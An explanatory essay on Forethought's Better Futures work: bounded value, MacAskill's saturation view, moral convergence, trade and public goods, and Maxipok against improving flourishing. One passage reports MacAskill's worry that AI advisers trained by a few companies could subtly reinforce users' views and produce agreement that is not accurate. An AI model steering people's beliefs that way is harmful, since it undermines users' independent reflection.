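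The evidence for such a large gap is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. They doubt that either man meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. We can learn little from such reports about minds that nobody has built. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even if we are unsure whether there is a large gap, we should expect one on average. They are right about the average, but this doesn't make a large gap any more likely.

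Linear views also seem fanatical. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Even if it is morally impermissible to take such a gamble, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that something seems wrong with ranking it above the guaranteed utopia. This is one reason to think that value is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good things can get.

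### Where the limit applies

The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, so that each extra unit of good adds less than the one before. But the universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so this view is linear in practice, and therefore fussy. For example, suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), and the rest of the universe already contains 1,000 units. If humanity adds two units, total value rises 1.998 times as much as if it adds one.

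To avoid this, we could apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. But such views can imply that we should prefer a plainly worse prospect for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. One plan adds 10 units in either case, so the total is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Another adds 21 units if there are none and nothing if there are 10, so the total is equally likely to be 21 or 10. The second plan is better for the universe, but if humanity's contribution counts for little beyond 10 units, the view implies that we should prefer the first, because it guarantees that we make a difference.

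Even if we accept this, we still have to decide how to combine good and bad. Suppose each good star system contains one common-sense utopia, each bad one contains an equal amount of misery, and *n* good systems are worth *n*/(*n* + 1). One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, just enough to be mostly-great. With *g* good systems and *b* bad ones, there are two ways to find the total:

- Separately: *g*/(*g* + 1) − *b*/(*b* + 1).
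- Jointly: subtract first, so that *n* = *g* − *b*, and then take *n*/(*n* + 1).

The table compares these with a linear view, assuming that humanity could reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars and that the best feasible future fills them all with common-sense utopias. The values are approximate.

| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.5 | 0.5 |
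| 10<sup>22</sup> good star systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one system is bad | 1 | just under 0.5 | 1 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> bad systems and 10<sup>17</sup> + 1 good ones | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0 | 0.5 |

The third row shows why the separate view is fussy. The good systems can bring the total to almost 1 at most, but a single bad system subtracts 0.5. Using one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all resources badly is therefore enough to stop the future from being mostly-great. If the universe's resources were scaled down to the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion, that share would be four millionths of a cent. This result depends on setting the limit so low that one solar system can get halfway to it. If we set it much higher, one bad system hardly matters, but neither does one common-sense utopia, and the view becomes roughly linear again. If there is no limit to how bad things can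 get, or if misery counts for more than happiness, even less misery is enough to stop the future from being mostly-great.

The joint view is easygoing, but the last row shows an odd implication. A million galaxies' worth of misery cancels out a million galaxies' worth of happiness, which leaves a future only as good as extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia makes that future mostly-great. Such a small addition shouldn't make so large a difference to how good the future is.

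Very bad futures raise another problem for the view. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the view may imply that we should prefer extinction. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outweighs a near-certainty of the best. If there is a limit, the view implies that once things are terrible enough, we should accept a gamble with equal chances of adding any amount of further suffering and of creating enough happiness to make up for the suffering that already exists.

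Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They have shown that it is hard to state an easygoing view precisely without implausible consequences. But linear views have implausible consequences too, including the gambles that led people to consider bounded views. Someone who finds those gambles less believable than a few odd results in vast and strange universes could reasonably keep an easygoing view.

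### When we don't know which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who is unsure which of three views is right and gives them equal probability. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on one view, which is linear, and 0.8 on each of the other two, which are bounded. The average is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53, which would seem to make common-sense utopia mostly-great.

They reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than previously thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Setting the value of that future to 1 again would make everything else worth less than a billionth of what it was before, so the linear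 view would lose almost all its influence over ordinary choices. They think it would be absurd to ignore a view because the universe turned out to be bigger than expected.

Other methods give more weight to the linear view, and the choice of method can change which plan looks best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with a bold plan, which has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the safe plan. Scaling each view by how widely its values vary across possible outcomes narrowly favours the safe plan. Comparing the views in pairs, looking for kinds of outcome on which they agree, strongly favours the bold plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right, but the two they find most plausible both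 give the linear view more influence than simple averaging does.

### Objections to the scoring

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so it can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objected that the series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or should be ignored.

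The omission changes the average a lot. In the five-factor model, the average future is worth 0.049. If we add a 5% chance of a future worth −1, the average becomes 0.95 × 0.049 − 0.05, which is slightly below zero. MacAskill expects missed opportunities to be more common than bad things created deliberately or by accident. In draft work he estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If that is right, an even smaller chance of a terrible future would cancel the value of the other futures.

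A future that scores 0.00001 may also sound barren and hollow. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse called this a mistake, because the joy, freedom and discovery in such a future could far exceed everything people have achieved so far. Our own world might score very low even without its pain and harm. But if he is right, a low score needn't reflect a loss to anyone living in that future. People who think a future is worse only if it is worse for somebody may see no reason to regret the missing 99.999%.

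The classification also assumes that a moral view can rank every pair of prospects, which MacAskill's series calls "a very substantive assumption" and leaves for further work. Many people would say that a small civilisation of close friends and a galaxy of blissful machines are too different to rank. The philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that only some views with gaps of this kind still allow measurement. Some people also reject the idea that one future can be better than another from an impartial point of view. The claim that most plausible views are fussy doesn't apply to them, and there may be many of them.

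Another reader accepted that most views are fussy but questioned what follows from this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. The reader thought of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. If we will probably miss the island whatever we do, reliable improvements might be worth more than trying to reach it. This objection concerns strategy and doesn't change the estimate of how much better the best futures could be.

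### A limit that comes from variety

The bounded views above limit value mainly to avoid fanatical gambles. MacAskill has since suggested a different reason for a limit. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he argues that variety is valuable in itself, so each extra copy of the same good thing adds less value.

He starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. Given a fixed amount of resources, standard theories recommend finding the kind of life that produces the most wellbeing and copying it as often as possible. The reasoning is short:

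1. Take a world of many different people who all have excellent lives.
2. Raise everyone to the level of the best-off person. This is an improvement, since it benefits some people and harms nobody.
3. Compare the result with a world that contains the same number of exact copies of the best-off person. Everyone in both worlds has the same level of wellbeing, so if only those levels matter, the two worlds are equally good.
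4. The world of copies is therefore better than the varied world we started with.

MacAskill finds this conclusion hard to believe and rejects the assumption that only levels of wellbeing matter. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a dark colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. The more light an area already has, the less another similar experience adds, and no area can exceed a certain brightness. He measures good and bad experiences separately, and the value of a world is the total light from the good ones minus the total from the bad ones.

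In a simplified version, the wheel has nine cells, and an intensity of *x* in a cell gives a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). The first unit of intensity adds 0.5, and the next two together add only 0.25. Copies of a single experience can light up at most six cells, so the value of a monoculture stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

The limit rules out the fanatical gambles. If a guaranteed future is worth a tenth of the maximum, it beats any gamble that has less than a 10% chance of success and yields nothing otherwise, however large the prize. MacAskill also uses the view to avoid Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of wonderful lives. To avoid it, he assumes that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the wheel. He acknowledges that he assumes this partly because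 it gives the result he wants.

Readers of the Forethought newsletter raised several objections. One pointed out that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes people worse off and benefits nobody. Another noted that one person's first taste of an M&M could count for more than perfect bliss for any number of people, if enough others had already had the same kind of bliss. A third asked why brightness should have a ceiling, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but never stops growing. With a logarithm, the repugnant conclusion would return for a large enough population.

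MacAskill's best defence against the M&M case is to suppose that an area's brightness grows almost in proportion to its intensity until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. The strange results then arise only in universes unlike anything we have experienced, which makes them less troubling in practice but doesn't remove them.

Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, didn't share the intuition about variety. He also thought it odd that our own achievements could become less valuable if we discovered that distant aliens had already created something similar. MacAskill answered that this happens only where the experiences overlap. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the map itself for treating experience as something with a fixed structure that people could measure and score.

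MacAskill thinks the most serious problem for the saturation view is how it handles suffering. If bad experiences also saturate, more misery of the same kind hardly matters in a universe that already has enough of it. If they don't, tiny chances of vast suffering can dominate our decisions, which makes the view fanatical again. He told 80,000 Hours that he claims only that the saturation view is the best option for anyone who rejects the total view, not that it is the best theory.

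The saturation view allows a wider range of futures to be near-best in one respect. On the total view, a near-best future has to devote most of its resources to one kind of life or to others almost as efficient. On the saturation view, many different mixtures could do about equally well, so a free society whose members pursue different ideals would have a natural advantage. The view also needn't treat one miserable star system as a disaster for the whole universe, because its suffering would cover only a small part of the range of possible bad lives.

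Until a civilisation is very large, the saturation view gives nearly the same answers as the total view, so scale still matters almost as much. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill suggests that coming close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If everyone in common-sense utopia had a million unique kinds of experience, and each generation had a hundred billion people, it would take ten million generations to reach a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>). Even then, each region of possible experience would have only a small part of its potential value, because a single experience adds little and the value grows slowly as more are added.

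The limit also applies to the whole universe, including whatever aliens have done. If the universe is as large as many cosmologists think, humanity can add only a little to the total, so the view is roughly linear in practice, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own argument. Common-sense utopia would score well for variety but would still be far too small to be mostly-great.

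## Would future people or AI systems find their way to the best outcome anyway?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, people may reach one if enough of them aim for it. They compare this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

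### Reasons to expect convergence

In the mailing-list post *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom (1997) suggested that most civilisations like ours might end up in one of a few states. Better technology lets people make the world fit their desires, and may eventually let them change those desires to fit their deeper ones. If influential people hold only a few ultimate goals, this process would lead to only a few outcomes. Bostrom didn't assume that these would be good. His candidates included maximal pleasure, but also maximal reproduction and annihilation. In one illustration, a zealous religion takes over the Earth and fills the cosmos with giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer.

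A more hopeful view is that civilisations which start out good enough would often "asymptote to the optimal track", getting ever closer to the best course. Bostrom mentioned this idea in a reply printed in Beckstead (2013), *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares it to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet either goes into orbit or crashes. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. Bostrom gave no argument for the idea in his reply, and added that differences in values and coordination might affect the long-run outcome by degrees.

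Past moral progress offers some support for the idea that future people would find their way to the best outcome. Prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries. The World Values Survey finds that as countries grow richer and move to knowledge-based work, their people tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

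People with very different outlooks also agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these disputes and point out errors in reasoning. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because the dictator would reflect, discover what was truly valuable and come to want it.

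### What people would have to agree on

For moral agreement to produce a mostly-great future by itself, it has to be widespread, accurate and motivating. If only a few people reach the correct view, others will decide how to use most of the resources. If everyone agrees on a mistaken view, nobody will be left to correct it. And people who know what is best but aren't motivated to pursue it will do something else. People who don't believe in objective moral facts can apply the same test if, as MacAskill suggests, they read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

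Convergence also requires people to want whatever is best, as such, which philosophers call wanting to do good *de dicto*. Someone who wants to do good *de re* wants a particular thing that she happens to believe is best. Suppose Alice is motivated in the first way and Beth in the second, and both give money to fight poverty because they believe nothing does more good. If they learned that something else did more good, Alice would switch, but Beth would carry on because she has no reason to follow an argument that leads away from her cause.

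A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, argued that people like Alice would tend to agree, because each is unsure what is best and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their probabilities for rival moral theories should converge once they pool their information. But the best-known such theorem assumes that everyone has the same prior probabilities. People who start with different moral intuitions have different priors, so they could share everything they know and still disagree.

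There may also be few people like Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people rarely act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality and eager to learn more. They mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power.

### How far reflection could take people

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a partly random walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart, they are less than two metres from each other after 10 metres, but about 17 miles from each other after 100 miles. People today have done so little moral reflection that they are like the walkers after 10 metres. With more reflection, their views could move much further apart, especially if some of them upload their minds and edit themselves, or take advice from AIs with different training and personalities.

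This is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it doesn't show that people's views will diverge. Strong arguments might lead everyone to the same view. The random walk assumes that arguments have no such effect, or that the effect is too weak to matter.

Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If groups no longer needed one another's approval, they might have less reason to keep their values similar.

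Moorhouse and MacAskill have several doubts about extrapolating from past progress. We judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries industrialised first and won the major wars, or because those values helped industrial economies to grow. They might no longer help growth once human labour has no economic value. On some moral views, history also includes large losses. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the country would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian might regret that the additional people never existed.

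Even if past moral progress was real, the strongest reason to doubt that it will continue is that much of it came from oppressed groups winning rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. That method wouldn't work for chickens, which can't organise, or for people who never come into existence, who can't complain. It also wouldn't work for digital minds that never object to their treatment, which companies could design.

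### Would superintelligent advice be enough?

People might not want to act on the results of reflection, even if enough computing power let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after ages of reflection they would give the money to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Even a sound argument might not move people who lack the background to follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

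*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a dictator might also learn what is good and not care. A dictator who expected moral knowledge to change their goals could avoid acquiring it, or commit their resources in advance so that a later change of heart made no difference.

The outcome may depend heavily on how companies design AI advisers. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill worried that these advisers could subtly reinforce people's existing ethical and political views. He would like them to help users reflect without promoting a particular moral theory. A handful of people at a few companies now make these design choices. If most of the world takes advice from the same few systems, people might come to agree because of how the systems were trained rather than because the arguments were good. Their agreement would be widespread and motivating, but might not be accurate.

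### Convergence with and without moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence starts from the dispute over moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is true, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same moral beliefs, but the correct view may seem alien to them. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong, just as some would rather not hear how much they ought to give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. People might then accept the truth and ignore it, as many who believe they should give more to charity already do.

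If there are no objective moral facts, people who reflect on their values have no common answer to converge on. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. They would also have to make similar choices about how to reflect, such as how far to trust intuitions that conflict with a simpler theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too vague to settle all of this.

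The argument that people would not converge if there are no moral facts relies heavily on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures is near-best. If many different mixtures of lives and experiences are near-best, as the saturation view allows, people could disagree about the details and still find each other's preferred futures almost as good as their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the common middle position, that humans would converge with one another but AIs and aliens would not, less plausible than either extreme. If human nature is too vague to make people converge, something else would have to, such as the strength of the arguments or what good experiences are like, and that could influence AIs as well.

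Someone who expects no convergence might decide to seek as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a rough calculation. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power and could increase that a hundredfold with a lifetime of effort. If nobody else will come to share your values, this might raise the value of the future by about one part in a million. If there is broad convergence and Flourishing is 10%, you could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 (0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001), and they think a dedicated person can do better than that. They treat the best feasible future as equally valuable in both cases, which someone who doubts convergence may not accept.

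### What very rich people would pay for

Perhaps people don't need to become saints, only rich. Economists call preferences quasilinear if they have the form

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is spending on oneself, with diminishing returns, and *y* is spending on something whose returns stay roughly constant, such as a moral cause. Suppose *f*(*x*) = √*x* and *g*(*y*) = 0.01*y*, with spending in dollars. Up to $2,500, an extra dollar does more for this person when spent on themselves. Beyond that, it does more when spent on the cause. With $2,000 they give nothing, with $10,000 they give 75%, and with $1 million they give 99.75%. People may become millions of times richer after AGI, so even a weak concern for the good could determine how they use nearly everything they own.

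But *g*(*y*) needn't represent anything good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people who build "endless temples to their favoured god". Selfish desires can also have constant returns, for example if someone wants more years of bliss, more copies of themselves, or a larger collection of galaxies. Competition can sustain selfish spending too. If only one person wants to be the richest, that desire is satisfied once they are, but if many people want to be the richest, most of them will always want more.

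Billionaires' current giving lends little support to the argument from wealth. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. They could give far more without touching their capital. So the argument does suggest that most resources will go to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, but it gives no reason to think those desires will be good.

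### Trade between people who disagree

If convergence is only partial, the people who want what is best could trade with everyone else. Suppose conservationists and utilitarians share 100 galaxies. The conservationists care mainly about the home galaxy, which is worth 95 points to them, while the other 99 are worth 5 points in total. The utilitarians want to fill space with happy lives, so each galaxy is worth 1 point to them. If the groups divide every galaxy equally, each group gets 50 points. If the conservationists instead take the home galaxy and the utilitarians take the rest, the conservationists get 95 points and the utilitarians get 99.

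A small group can gain too, but how much depends on its starting share. If the utilitarians own only 1% of each galaxy, their part of the home galaxy is worth 0.95 points to the conservationists, who would give up at most 19% of the distant galaxies for it. The utilitarians would go from 1 galaxy's worth of resources to nearly 20, which is still far short of half. They would do much better if the conservationists didn't care about distant galaxies at all.

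Groups might also trade because they differ in patience or in their attitudes to risk. Sometimes they can share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. AI could make such deals easier by searching for them and enforcing the contracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if the target is narrow, the most likely route to a mostly-great future is partial convergence followed by trade.

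### What could prevent good trades

Trade helps much less when groups compete for the same resources. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with a different kind of ideal life, neither can offer the other anything without giving up something it values highly. Similar outlooks can even make trade harder. People who worship different gods may want the same temples, while someone who cares mainly about nature could bargain easily with either group. Great wealth makes this problem more common, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants are left with desires for which each extra unit of resources matters as much as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the right way, such people might make up about one in 100 of those who want resources without limit.

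Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose people used 10% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counted ten times as much as a unit of good, the top of the range in MacAskill's draft estimate for suffering. The future would then be worth 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction. On some bounded views, a far smaller share would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill are optimistic about trade, but they say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that researchers hesitate to publish on the subject because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

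Concentrated power could also prevent good trades by excluding the people who would make them. If one person in 1,000 would reach the right view, a group of ten randomly chosen rulers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one. People who seize power are not a random sample, so the odds for a small group may be worse.

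Sharing power widely doesn't guarantee good results either. A majority might ban something that matters little to it but that a minority values above all else. The timing of a bargain also matters. One made before people become very rich might satisfy most of them with few resources, because they would mostly want ordinary goods, whereas later they may want galaxies.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

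Trade between people who all want resources without limit looks more promising if they share at least one goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) examines things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations not at all. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 unit to everyone, the results for each person are:

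- If everyone creates simulations: 1,000.
- If everyone creates the shared good: 1,000,000.
- If everyone else creates the shared good and this person creates simulations: 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999.

Everyone gains a thousandfold by cooperating, but each person does slightly better by letting the others pay. This is the free-rider problem.

A second example adds basic needs. A person who spends *x* dollars on basic needs and *y* on simulations, in a world that spends *g* on the shared good, gets utility of √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*. They value a dollar spent on simulations five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. The table shows how people would spend $100 trillion.

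| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost everything | nothing |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which is enough to outweigh their strong preference for simulations. With fewer than five billion people, the spending per dollar given would be too small to outweigh that preference.

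Voluntary contracts may not be enough to fund a shared good. Forethought models 1,000 people who value spending on the shared good 1% as much as spending on their own simulations. Each can promise to pay $1 if at least 900 sign. Success would be worth $9 to each person, but in the model it has only about a one-in-three chance, because people hope that enough others will sign without them. People might also edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

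Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a more speculative proposal that would need no taxes. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, so if you choose the shared good, many of them probably do too. This would remove the temptation to free-ride, and could motivate even a dictator. But it would work only for people who accept such evidence as a reason to act, even though they can't affect what the distant beings do.

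Some plausible preferences would make this scheme fail. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so making the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it. People may also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. If a nationalist values the good of the nation 100 times as much as a universal good, cooperating with one billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as cooperating with ten billion people worldwide.

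The shared good might also be worthless or harmful. People could agree to leave most of space empty or to punish wrongdoers excessively. If cooperation works, how selfish people are may matter less, and what they have in common may matter more. That makes altruism easier to come by, but it doesn't make people's views about what is good more accurate.

### If nobody aims at the best

Self-interest might produce a near-best future even if few people aim for one. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, and humanity has become much richer although few people were trying to enrich the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill think self-interest could lead to a near-best future if the value of the future depends only on wellbeing and people recognise the best experiences once they have them. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds very different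 from ours, and self-interest gives nobody a reason to create such minds. It might even lead people to create digital servants with bad lives.

Some things that people pursue as a means to something else, such as knowledge, may also be good in themselves. People would still produce less of them than if they wanted them for their own sake. For example, someone who buys books to be well read will own fewer than someone who collects them.

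### How MacAskill's estimate changed

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later persuaded him to raise this to around 10%, but after studying them in more depth he lowered it to between 5% and 10%. He puts the figure well above zero mainly because a minority with the right values could trade for much of what it wants. He goes no higher because of threats, concentrated power and competition for resources. In a forum comment, he said he expects humanity to get the future badly wrong even if AI alignment goes well.

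These percentages are judgements rather than model outputs. They are averages, so they don't imply that a typical future would be worth 5% or 10%. For example, an 8% chance of a future worth 90%, with every other future worth almost nothing, would give an expected value of about 7%.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a critic argued that the future's value would average about zero, because self-modification and selection would make future people so different from us. On this view, people's values could drift far enough to produce as much bad as good, which takes the random walk further than Moorhouse and MacAskill do.

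## Does preventing catastrophe matter more than improving the futures where we survive?

If MacAskill is right that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 5% to 10% of what it could, then even the futures that longtermists have worked to protect would lack most of the possible value. That looks like a reason to work on improving them. But Bostrom has argued since 2003 that people who want to do good impartially should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe.

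### Bostrom's case for Maxipok

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom starts with an argument for developing technology quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second we delay settling them. If computers around those stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. A utilitarian's top priority would therefore seem to be speeding up technology.

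Bostrom still puts safety first, calling the reduction of existential risk the utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He reasons that if a settled civilisation would last a billion years, raising the probability that it ever exists by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of its history, whereas people today could bring settlement forward by only years or decades.

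His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* makes a similar argument without assuming that people settle space. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people will live for a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people today would. The paper also defends Maxipok, the principle that those pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, though Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb at best.

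These calculations compare survival with speed and with saving lives today, but not with improving the future. A change that made the whole billion years 1% better would also be worth 10 million years of history, so the size of the future is as good a reason to improve it as to protect it. The case for Maxipok therefore requires a further reason to think that such changes are impossible or too small to matter.

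Parfit's best-known argument about extinction has the same gap. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. If we count only the present generation, the step from the first to the second is much worse than the step from the second to the third. Parfit thought the reverse was true once we count later generations, because only extinction prevents all of them from existing. That assumes the survivors' descendants would eventually recover. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes a reply by Alexandrie and Eden. In their framework, some disasters permanently lower the population in proportion to the initial loss. If value adds up across lives, a certain and permanent loss of 1% of the population is then as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

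### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill's alternative is to consider Flourishing as well as Surviving. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) starts from a Surviving of 0.8 and a Flourishing of 0.1, a product of 0.08, and compares two ways to fix the future completely:

- Remove all risk of catastrophe this century. The value rises to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value.
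- Make sure that survivors reach a best feasible future. The value rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 72%.

The shortfall in Flourishing is therefore 36 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe. On these numbers, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating that risk. The table shows the 36-fold case alongside the range of estimates from a companion essay, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

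| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from fixing Surviving | Gain from fixing Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratio grows so quickly because it is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing. If the probability of surviving is 0.8 and the probability of flourishing is 0.1, these odds are 4 and 9, so the ratio is 36. At 0.99 and 0.01, both odds are 99 and the ratio is 9,801. A reader who is slightly more optimistic about survival and slightly more pessimistic about flourishing can therefore get almost any ratio. Forethought settles on a ratio of around 100.

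A larger problem isn't always the better one to work on. Fixing Flourishing would mean guaranteeing a result that, by the definition of "best feasible", now has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A century with almost no risk of catastrophe is much easier to imagine. A donor's choice should depend on how far their money would move each number. If it could raise either one by a percentage point, raising Flourishing would do 8 times as much good (0.8 ÷ 0.1), not 36 times. If it could raise Surviving by a full point but Flourishing by only a tenth of a point, the donor should choose Surviving.

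### When saving the world makes it worse

The two aims can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, splits the impact of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. We compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. The action's impact is

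(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The rest is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok works well if, in the highest-stakes decisions, the actions with the greatest total impact also have nearly the greatest existential impact.

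In MacAskill and Assadi's example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If we give the future without this government a value of 1, then:

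- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
- Total: −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

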